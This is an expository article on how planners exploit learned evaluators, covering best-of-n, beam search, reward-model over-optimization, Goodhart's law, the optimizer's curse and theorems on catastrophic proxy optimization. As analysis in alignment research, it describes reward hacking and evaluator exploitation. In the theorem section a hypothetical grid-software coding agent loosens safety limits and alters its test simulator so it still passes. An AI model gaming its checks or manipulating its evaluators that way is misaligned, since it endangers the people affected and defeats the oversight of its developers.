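# How the Choice of Planning Method Affects the Exploitation of Learned Evaluators

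## Planners, learned evaluators and what it means to exploit one

A planner is a procedure that proposes courses of action and chooses one of them. Many AI planners choose using a learned evaluator, a function fitted to data that scores each plan. Such an evaluator might score chess positions, a robot's movement sequences or another model's draft answers. The evaluator only approximates what its designers care about, so some plans get higher scores than they deserve, and a planner that looks for high scores will tend to find them. How often it finds them depends partly on the planner, because two planners with the same evaluator can search different plans, use the scores differently and run into different errors.

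### The setup

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple system that contains all the parts. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school maths problems, and a second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The system returned the solution with the highest estimate. The researchers trained the verifier on earlier solutions, which they marked right or wrong by the final answer alone. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning therefore counted as correct, which is one way errors get into an evaluator.

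A plan x is, in this case, a complete written solution. The base distribution p(x) is the probability that the language model writes x before any scoring. The proxy score s(x) is the number the verifier assigns to x. The true value v(x) is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the planner has no access to it. A selection rule turns scores into a choice, which gives a new distribution q(x), the probability that the whole system returns x. Much of the literature calls p and q policies, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that an action for a language model can be a single token (a word or piece of a word), one reasoning step or an entire solution.

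Evaluators differ in what they score. A reward model scores a finished output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people compare pairs of outputs and developers fit the scores so that the probability of preferring a to b is σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the score and σ is the logistic function. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well.

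A process reward model scores the steps of an unfinished solution. *FunPRM* (2026) defines the score as reflecting how likely the reasoning so far is to end in a correct answer. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so developers often have the base model finish the partial solution several times and use the fraction of correct answers as the label. If six of eight answers are correct, the label is 0.75.

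A value function estimates the total future reward from a state or partial plan. In a maths problem the only reward comes from the final answer, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. A process reward model trained on sampled continuations is therefore effectively a value function, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes its own model this way. The estimate depends on which model completes the solution, so a correct partial solution gets a low value if the base model usually fails to finish it correctly. Other process reward models predict only whether the latest step is correct. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests both types and uses separate names for them.

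### Six ways to turn scores into a choice

Maximizing over all plans means comparing every possible plan and returning the one with the highest proxy score, so the base distribution has no influence on the result. This is an idealization for text, because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with their length.

The maths example uses best-of-n. The planner draws n complete plans independently from the base distribution, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. A plan that the base model almost never generates can be returned only if it is among the n draws.

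Beam search scores plans before they are finished. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, the planner might hold 64 partial solutions, keep the eight with the highest scores, and permanently discard the rest. It then extends each of the eight in eight ways to get 64 again, and repeats the process until the solutions are complete.

Monte Carlo tree search also works on partial plans, but it can return to a branch it left earlier. In each round, it follows branches that have scored well or have had few visits, then adds a new step. It estimates the step's value with a value function or by playing the plan out to the end, and uses the result to update every branch above. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the many variants for language models, which differ in what counts as a node, which evaluator scores it and how results update the branches above.

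Trajectory optimization is common in robotics and other control problems. A learned world model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and the planner adjusts the sequence to raise the predicted total reward, either by following gradients or by repeatedly resampling around the best sequences so far. Errors in both the predicted future and the predicted reward therefore affect the score.

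Sampling in proportion to score gives up on finding a maximum. The planner draws from the tilted distribution, q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/β), in which the temperature β sets how strongly scores count: near zero only the top-scoring plan survives, and at very large values q returns to p. Exact sampling is impractical for language models, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out, because the normalizing constant sums over every possible continuation. One approximation, soft best-of-n, draws n plans and then picks among them at random with weights exp(s(x)/β). (Khalaf and colleagues write λ for 1/β, and some papers use the letter β itself for that inverse, so a "large β" can mean strong selection or weak.)

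### Three failures that look alike

An exploit is a plan whose proxy score is far above its true value. Snell and colleagues found examples in their searches on competition maths. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that carried almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Reports of "reward hacking" include cases like these, but they cover at least three different kinds of failure, and it matters which one an experiment measured.

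The mildest form of exploitation is overestimation, where the chosen plan is worse than its score suggests. Suppose the solutions a planner returns have an average verifier score of 0.95, but only 80% of them are right. Anyone relying on the score would be overconfident, but if a single unselected solution is right half the time, selection has still helped a lot. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the limiting case: an evaluator equal to the true value plus a positive constant overstates every plan but still ranks them all perfectly, so more selection does no harm. Overestimation arises more naturally whenever a planner picks the highest of many noisy estimates, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the pool of candidate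 actions grew, the predicted scores of the chosen actions became increasingly too optimistic. This does not by itself establish that the actions got worse.

Over-optimization occurs when further selection makes the chosen outputs worse. Khalaf and colleagues define it using a parameter, such as n in best-of-n, that raises both the expected proxy score and the distance from the base distribution. Hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the expected true value falls below its level at the threshold while the proxy score keeps rising. In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues found that their system improved as it ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then declined, which they attributed to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on the same problem set, GSM8K.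 Over-optimization is always judged against a less selected choice, so a planner past its threshold may still do much better than the base model alone.

Mistaken pruning comes from the opposite error, in which the evaluator scores a good partial plan too low and the planner discards it. Yu and colleagues detect this by finishing each partial solution several times (four for GSM8K, 16 for the harder MATH problems) and calling it valid if any attempt reaches the right answer. A selection step fails if valid candidates were available and the planner kept none. Best-of-n can also pass over a correct solution, but it scores only complete solutions. In beam search, one bad score at the second step removes a partial solution and every complete solution that would have continued from it.

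A planner can mistakenly prune good candidates without exploiting its evaluator. A beam search can lose accuracy as its budget grows even if none of the scores it acted on were too high. Distinguishing this from over-optimization requires more than an accuracy curve; it requires examining the discarded candidates or the true value of the highest-scoring plans.

### Goodhart's law, in four parts

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of this effect, and much of the work on learned evaluators uses their terms.

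- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's noise, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone (the example is from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that leaves the goal behind, as when a teacher raises the grades and nobody has learned anything more.
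- Adversarial: another agent with different goals acts on its knowledge of the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The first two need only selection, which every planner performs, and they correspond fairly closely to the first two failures above. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward models against a known standard. They show that if the proxy is the true value plus well-behaved independent noise, the true value falls short of the score but still rises with it, which is overestimation without over-optimization. They attribute actual declines in true value mainly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then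 push answers past the length where that holds.

The distinction between the two is not entirely firm, because noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Causal effects can look just like regressional ones. For example, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case selecting for length adds words without adding information. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to produce adversarial effects by deliberately manipulating a reward model, but they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

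### Measuring distance from the base distribution

Selection pressure needs a unit, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what the planner returns and what the base model would have written:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x))

The sum is over all plans, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. Suppose the base model writes each of four solutions, A to D, with probability 0.25. A planner that returns A 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has moved 0.7 · ln 2.8 + 3 · 0.1 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.45 nats from the base model. A planner that always returns A has moved ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, and one that doesn't use the scores has moved 0.

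The figure is 1.39 whether A is the correct solution or an exploit, because KL divergence measures how far probability has moved but not where it went. Small distances are not necessarily safe. If the base model writes an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and a planner returns it once in 20 while leaving the relative odds of everything else unchanged, the exploit becomes 50 times as common with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Wahi concludes that distance alone cannot rank methods by vulnerability, since a method may move far from the base model towards outputs that the evaluator scores accurately. Gao and colleagues likewise advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across different methods, although it gave them clean trends within one method.

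### The question

Evaluator error is usually reported as an average over held-out data, but this is the wrong measure for a planner. As Liu and colleagues put it in their statistical treatment, the shortfall that matters is the one at the option the optimizer selects. That option depends on the planner and may be unlike anything in the data.

To make this exact, suppose s and v are on a common scale and s is shifted so that its average error over the base distribution is zero. Without the shift, Wahi's harmless constant would make every plan count as an exploit. For a margin δ, let E be the set of plans with s(x) − v(x) > δ. The probability of choosing an exploit is then q(E), the total probability that q gives to plans in E. The question is how q(E) and the expected true value change when one planner replaces another, with the task, base distribution and evaluator held fixed. Expected true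 value matters separately because mistaken pruning can lower it even when q(E) does not rise. Holding the evaluator fixed rules out retraining it on the plans it misjudged, which Wahi treats separately as co-adaptation.

A fair comparison also has to give the planners equal effort, but researchers measure effort differently. Yu and colleagues count complete solutions. Snell and colleagues count sampled answers, and add to the count for a version of beam search that extends each candidate a few steps before scoring it. Gao and colleagues compare methods at equal KL divergence and again at equal proxy score, and the methods look much more alike on the second measure. The choice of measure can decide the result. At equal compute, for example, a planner may appear safer simply because it is worse at finding high scores.

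## Why the highest-scoring option disappoints: the optimizer's curse

Even an evaluator that is right on average about every plan tends to overestimate the value of the one a planner picks, because choosing the highest score favours plans with positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the argument applies equally to a planner with a learned evaluator.

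### Why unbiased scores overstate the winner

Suppose each score s(x) is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value v(x) if developers rebuilt the evaluator many times from fresh data. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan with the highest true value. Then

s(w) − v(w) ≥ s(w) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b)

The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the second because no plan has a higher score than w. The errors do not affect which plan is b, so b's error, s(b) − v(b), averages zero. The winner's error is always at least as large as b's, so its average is zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this version of the proof, which does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

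In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest score averages 0.85, so someone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The choice does no harm in this example because the options are equally good. Gelman (2026) makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, which is different from a bad decision.

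Equal options are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values apart, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as the best option becomes easier to identify. An error in their simulation made it appear to shrink much too fast. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave new figures:

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
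|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them. At a separation of one standard deviation, the printed number understates the problem by more than half.

Errors that all the options share cause less bias. If the estimates for several ways of developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess shifts them all in the same direction and gives none an advantage. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to get an estimate that is too high or too low. The estimate for the chosen option is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case there is no bias.

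### How the error grows with the number of candidates

When n options are equally good, the expected disappointment is the expected maximum of their n errors. For standard normal errors, this is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because large normal errors are rare. The chance that an error exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²/2), so about one of n errors should exceed t when n · exp(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln n).

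This formula gets the rate of growth right, but its values are too high for practical numbers of candidates. It gives 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72 for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates.

The expected maximum error can grow much faster with other error distributions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers errors whose chance of exceeding t falls off like exp(−t^θ), and shows that the expected maximum for n candidates grows as (ln n)^(1/θ). Normal errors correspond to θ = 2. At θ = 1/2, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the leading term by nine, compared with about 1.7 for normal errors.

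Hu and Tang measured the curse in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps each rewrite that scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, which make each score less noisy, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### What selection still achieves

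Now let the true values differ. Suppose that v is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and that the score is s = v + e, where e is an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². Because v and s are jointly normal, the expected true value at a given score lies on a straight line with slope Cov(v, s)/Var(s). Independence makes the covariance τ² and the variance of the score τ² + σ², so

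E[v | s] = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (s − μ)

This is the shrinkage formula, and Gao and colleagues use it to model regressional Goodhart. If true values and errors vary equally, the slope is one half, and a plan that scores 4 points above average is worth 2 points above average. For τ = σ = 1 and μ = 0, best-of-n would give these averages:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
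| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between score and true value widens with every row, but the true value keeps rising. A perfect evaluator would find a plan worth 2.51 among 100 candidates, so the errors lose about 29% of the possible gain. Even with these errors, choosing a lower-scoring plan never gives a better result on average.

That guarantee is relative to a random draw from the same candidates, so a planner that already has a good plan can still replace it with a worse one. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instructions. They show that if every candidate is slightly worse than the current version, each candidate that wins by luck lowers performance while the system records a gain. On one task, runs with 16 questions ended about 0.6 points below where they started, a difference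 within the noise, while their recorded scores rose by 12.5 points.

### When selection lowers true value

Gao and colleagues did see true value fall as the proxy score rose, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must have failed.

If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a good plan with moderate luck. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a planner that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted plans falls back toward the average before selection as the threshold rises, so extreme selection loses the benefit of mild selection.

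The average true value of the selected plans cannot fall below the average for all plans if the errors are independent of the plans. A plan with true value v clears a threshold t if its error is at least t − v, and the probability of that never falls as v rises. Selection can favour worse-than-average plans only if the errors depend on the plan.

This can happen when errors are larger for unusual plans because the evaluator saw few of them in training. Suppose 99% of plans are ordinary, with an average true value of 0, and 1% are unusual, with an average of −1. True values have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The evaluator is unbiased for each group, so errors average zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for ordinary plans and 5 for unusual ones. Among plans that score above 3, most are ordinary and the average true value is about 1.5. Among those that score above 6, nearly 99%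 are unusual and the average true value is about −0.6. This happens even though none of these distributions is heavy-tailed in the technical sense.

Kwa and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which true values are standard normal and errors have a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. The average true value is about 0.74 for plans scoring above 1 but only 0.34 for plans scoring above 3, because mediocre plans with lucky errors crowd out the good ones. (They state that it tends to 0 under extreme selection. The limit is actually 1, but their point stands, since independent light-tailed errors would have let it grow without bound.)

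The error can also be directly correlated with low true value. If the covariance between error and true value is c, the slope in the shrinkage formula becomes (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c), which matches the result for threshold selection in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). With τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point on average. An evaluator this bad would fail an ordinary held-out test, because true value would fall as scores rose even at low scores. True value can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the score changes as scores get higher.

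Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. Selection then drives the true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore does not reliably indicate the danger when errors depend on the plan.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize KL divergence from the base model, hoping to keep it where the scores are reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed. However high the target score and however small the KL budget, some distribution stays within the budget and has an average score above the target.

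The construction moves a tiny amount of probability to enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t⁻³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the base model. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t) instead, the first change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. When the extreme scores come from error, the average score can grow without limit while the true value stays about where it was in the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

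They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the optimal policy without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, text from a chat model and an automated search for high-scoring strings. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. Using the best string from the search 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore favor dependence between error and true value as the explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, though they could not rule out that the reward models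 in that study had heavier tails.

In response to the theorem, Zhang and colleagues replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of individual plans more severely. They prove that, for tails of the exp(−t^θ) type, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. Best-of-n has a similar built-in limit because it can't make any plan more than n times as likely as before. These results don't cover power-law tails like the t⁻³ example, and they bound the proxy score but don't guarantee that true value improves.

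### Correcting the forecast and changing the choice

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as evidence and replacing it with the expected true value given that evidence, a Bayesian approach they call "disciplined skepticism". If the assumptions about true values and errors are correct, the expected disappointment is zero. But when all scores are equally noisy, the shrinkage formula pulls them towards the mean by the same proportion and doesn't change their order, so the planner picks the same plan and only forecasts its value more accurately.

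Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. In the example above, an unusual plan that scores 8 has an expected true value of −1 + (8 + 1)/26 ≈ −0.65, while an ordinary plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. A planner that applied the right formula to each group would choose the ordinary plan and avoid the decline. This requires knowing which plans are unusual and how large the evaluator's errors on them are, and developers often lack this information. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a version of shrinkage that estimates the spread of true values from the scores. It becomes unreliable with few options and can lower the estimate for a truly outstanding option too much.

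A planner can also use shrinkage to decide when to keep its current option. Hu and Tang tested a rule that accepts a rewrite only if its expected improvement is still positive after shrinkage. The rule improved isolated decisions, but complete runs using it ended 2.1 points (± 1.1) below runs that accepted any higher-scoring rewrite.

The other remedy is to score the winner again with an independent evaluator. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) analyses this "double estimator", in which one set of estimates is used to choose the option and a second set, from separate data, is used to estimate its value. The second set's errors did not affect the choice, so its estimate for the winner is right on average. If the chosen plan is poor, the second score will show this on average, but it won't identify a better plan.

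Better forecasts can still improve later choices that rely on them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value in the next state, so an overestimate at one step inflates the estimates for earlier steps. Van Hasselt tested it on roulette, where almost every bet loses about five cents per dollar on average and the best action is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning valued every one-dollar bet at more than $22. Double Q-learning, which keeps two value functions and uses each to value the action the other selects, approached the correct values much faster. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that a neural-network version reduced overestimation and did better overall than an earlier method on 57 Atari games. However, Double Q-learning tends to underestimate values, and *On the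 Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that it can also get stuck on poor solutions. Tree search, like Q-learning, takes the maximum of estimates that are themselves based on maximums.

A second score helps a planner that makes a single choice only if the planner uses it to choose. The planner could reject the top-scoring plan if its second score is too low, or average the two scores for every plan. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, averaging two equally noisy, independent evaluators would raise the winner's true value from 1.77 to about 2.05. But once both scores have influenced the choice, neither gives an unbiased forecast of the chosen plan's value.

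Berman and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated experiments with two treatments. Methods that use separate data to choose a treatment and to estimate its effect gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were similar. Using all the data to pick the treatment with the higher average led to the best choices whenever the treatments differed.

Re-scoring also depends on the second evaluator making different mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that training the second model on separate data is not enough if both models make the same wrong assumptions. For example, two reward models trained on different halves of the same human comparisons might both overrate long answers. If both evaluators share half of the error variance in the 100-candidate example, the second still overstates the winner's value by about 0.89, half the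 original error of 1.77.

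## Maximizing over all possible plans

The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of candidates grows. In the limiting case, the planner considers every possible plan, and its probability of choosing an exploit, q(E), is either 0 or 1, ignoring ties. If one exploit outscores every good plan, the planner always returns it, however unlikely anyone was to propose it.

Suppose an evaluator scores a trillion plans. The best plan is worth 10, and every score is correct except that one worthless plan gets 11. The average error is 11 trillionths of a point, so no ordinary held-out test would reveal a problem. Best-of-100 approximates full maximization with a small sample. If every plan is equally likely under the base distribution, it would sample the bad plan about once in ten billion runs, while a full maximizer would return that plan every time.

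Random noise alone would not be this harmful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible plans of 100 tokens. If their errors were independent and normal, the largest error would be about 46 standard deviations. But if true values were also normal, the shrinkage formula would still apply, and the plan with the highest score would be very good. Even with this many plans, we should expect that plan to be worse than average only if the errors depend on the plan.

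### The case against full maximization

Some alignment researchers argue that nobody should build a powerful AI that searches all possible plans for the one its evaluator rates highest, because the search would exploit errors in any evaluator that developers can realistically produce. The argument has three premises.

First, a rich plan space contains plans that fool the evaluator. Suppose the goal is to make as many diamonds as possible. One evaluator might use a world model to predict the state of the world in 100 years and count the diamonds. The plan with the highest score might put diamonds in place only for the count, create objects that the program miscounts as diamonds, or lead to a situation where the world model's predictions are wildly wrong. Another evaluator might be a panel of thoughtful people with thousands of years to study each plan. But a plan can be any long sequence of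 actions, and some sequences could confuse or manipulate the panel into giving an enormous score. Choosing a simpler goal, such as planting flowers, does not solve this, since the evaluator still has to score every possible way of appearing to achieve it. A planner with only a few actions and a short horizon would be much easier to secure.

A planner can exploit its evaluator without breaking into the computer that calculates its reward. Even if the evaluator is a function inside the planner that nothing in the outside world can alter, some inputs will still receive scores that are too high.

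The second premise is that maximization finds these plans. In everyday choices, an extra option is harmless as long as people can tell whether it's better than what they already have, because they can ignore it if it isn't. A full maximizer has to score every plan, so its evaluator must be accurate on the most misleading plans as well as on typical ones.

The third premise is that the planner predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it chose plans by method Y. If it did, it could work out that scoring every plan and choosing the highest-scoring one would probably give it a plan that exploits errors in its evaluator. It would then have a reason, by its own standards, to search differently.

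The proposed alternative is to train agents to care about the outcome itself and to use evaluations only as an aid. In a thought experiment that illustrates the difference, one child wants to work hard at school, while another wants his mother to rate him as hard-working. They behave alike at first, but as the second child comes to understand his mother better, he notices that she rates him more highly when he spends time near a teacher she is attracted to, and he starts to look for other quirks in her judgement. The first child thinks of two or three ways to study, drawing on habits that have worked before, and picks the one that seems best. He can still misjudge a plan badly, but he isn't looking for plans he would misjudge.

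An AI built like the first child would consider few plans and deliberately avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. How to train such an agent reliably is an open question. The proposal is only a sketch, with no measured performance to compare with that of other planners.

### How well the replies hold up

Critics reply that this alternative still leaves a conflict, now between the programmer and the agent. A programmer who tries to make an agent value diamonds may end up with one that values something slightly different, perhaps because training once rewarded a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. A plan that is a clever new method by the agent's standards could then be an exploit by the programmer's. Defenders answer that their design requires getting only the agent's values right, while the other design requires both a robust evaluator and an agent that pursues its scores. But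 two small errors can do less damage than one large one, so the number of things that can go wrong doesn't determine which design is safer.

This reply successfully answers the claim that direct values make the problem disappear, but it is a weaker defense of exhaustive search. If two planners have the same flawed values, and one compares three sensible plans while the other compares every possible plan, only the second is certain to find the worst flaw. The safety of a short list still depends on how the plans were generated. If developers trained the plan generator to produce high-scoring plans, much of the search took place before the planner saw its three options.

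Another reply is that a better evaluator could allow for its own mistakes by returning an error instead of a score for plans that look suspicious or unfamiliar. This effectively creates a new scoring function that equals s(x) for plans that pass the check and minus infinity for all others. A maximizer returns the highest-scoring plan that passes, so the check has to work on every plan in the space. Reducing the number of exploits from a billion to one achieves nothing if the remaining one still has the highest score. Awarding points to plans that would improve the evaluator doesn't help either, unless at least one of them outscores every plan that fools the current evaluator.

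Some evaluators can be fully maximized without being exploited. One that gives 1 to a plan the developers have written out and 0 to everything else is safe, but maximizing it can't produce a new plan. A correct proof checker is more useful, since any proof it accepts is valid, however strange it looks. Both are exact rules, though, and the argument concerns evaluators that must judge open-ended plans their developers could not have written or fully checked.

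Reflection can help more if the planner applies it to the search. An agent that predicts the result of an exhaustive search and decides not to run it avoids the third premise by giving up full maximization.

A more practical objection is that agents that don't maximize will lose to those that do. If so, safety would require either making maximization safe or getting everyone to agree not to use it. In rich domains, however, nobody can search every plan, so the real competitors all use approximations. A planner also gains no resources from a high-scoring plan that doesn't work. The objection is strongest where additional search still finds better plans, as it did up to about 400 solutions per problem in the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues. A developer gives up real performance by stopping well short of that point, but loses nothing by stopping when true value begins to fall.

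Replacing the maximum with a random choice that favours high scores is not enough either, because the tilted distribution gives nearly all of its probability to a plan with a large enough score, even when β is well above zero.

### A theorem about perfect optimization

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of the argument in which the agent knows its environment and optimizes perfectly. A designer has a true reward function r*, which gives each outcome a value from −1 to 1. The agent instead receives a proxy reward r̂, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward from all available policies. Both reward functions are consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about.

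The definition of catastrophe relies on two baselines:

- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies still is an example of such a policy.
- The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimizing a reward function chosen without that information. This might mean a superintelligent robot rearranging the world to satisfy a randomly initialized neural network.

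Marklund and colleagues focus on cases where V̄ is near zero and V₀ is much higher, so an incompetent agent is safer than one that competently pursues an arbitrary goal. They place a safety threshold V† between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic, even if it involves no deaths or physical destruction.

Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid, with a proxy reward based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of outages and changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The utility could rule out any trick it knew about, but it would have to anticipate all of them before the agent started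 work.

The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about r* that r̂ must contain to keep performance at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/α) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left side is the mutual information between the two reward functions, in bits. Bern(v) is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability v, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The constant α measures attainability. In each possible environment, there is a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome. Averaging this probability over the environments gives one number for each outcome, and α is the largest of these numbers.

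A simplified case shows where the factor 1/α comes from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes fall at random into L = 1/α groups. Only one group will be reachable, and the designer doesn't know which. Once the agent finds out, it brings about the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. For this to be safe often enough, the top-ranked outcomes across the groups must be safe much more often than randomly chosen ones. This requires a certain amount of information per group, which is the KL term. Because rewards in different groups are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer has to supply L times that amount in total.

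With a threshold of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If α is one in a billion, the proxy reward must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, of information about the designer's preferences. A human comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 4 billion comparisons. The text used to train a large language model is far larger than half a gigabyte, but only the information in it about the designer's preferences would count.

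Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and picking out one of many safe outcomes can take far fewer bits than describing it in full. For the term to reach a terabyte in the example above, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be around 2^(−16 trillion). The theorem gives no reason to expect a value that small in practice.

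The bound depends most on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning the reward of one gives no information about any other. Learned evaluators, however, are useful because they generalize. A second theorem allows an extreme form of generalization, in which outcomes are divided into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound stays the same except that α now measures the chance of reaching any of the outcomes in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that α would still be tiny if the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all reachable or all unreachable. But if a capable agent could reach even one of the cells half the time, α would be at least 0.5, and the bound in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to 8 or fewer.

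The proof also assumes that the value of outcomes doesn't depend on which ones are attainable, and that the proxy reward stays fixed. The fixed reward is the easiest of these assumptions to change. Marklund and colleagues propose avoiding the result through continual feedback, since a designer who can correct the agent as it works doesn't need to anticipate every situation.

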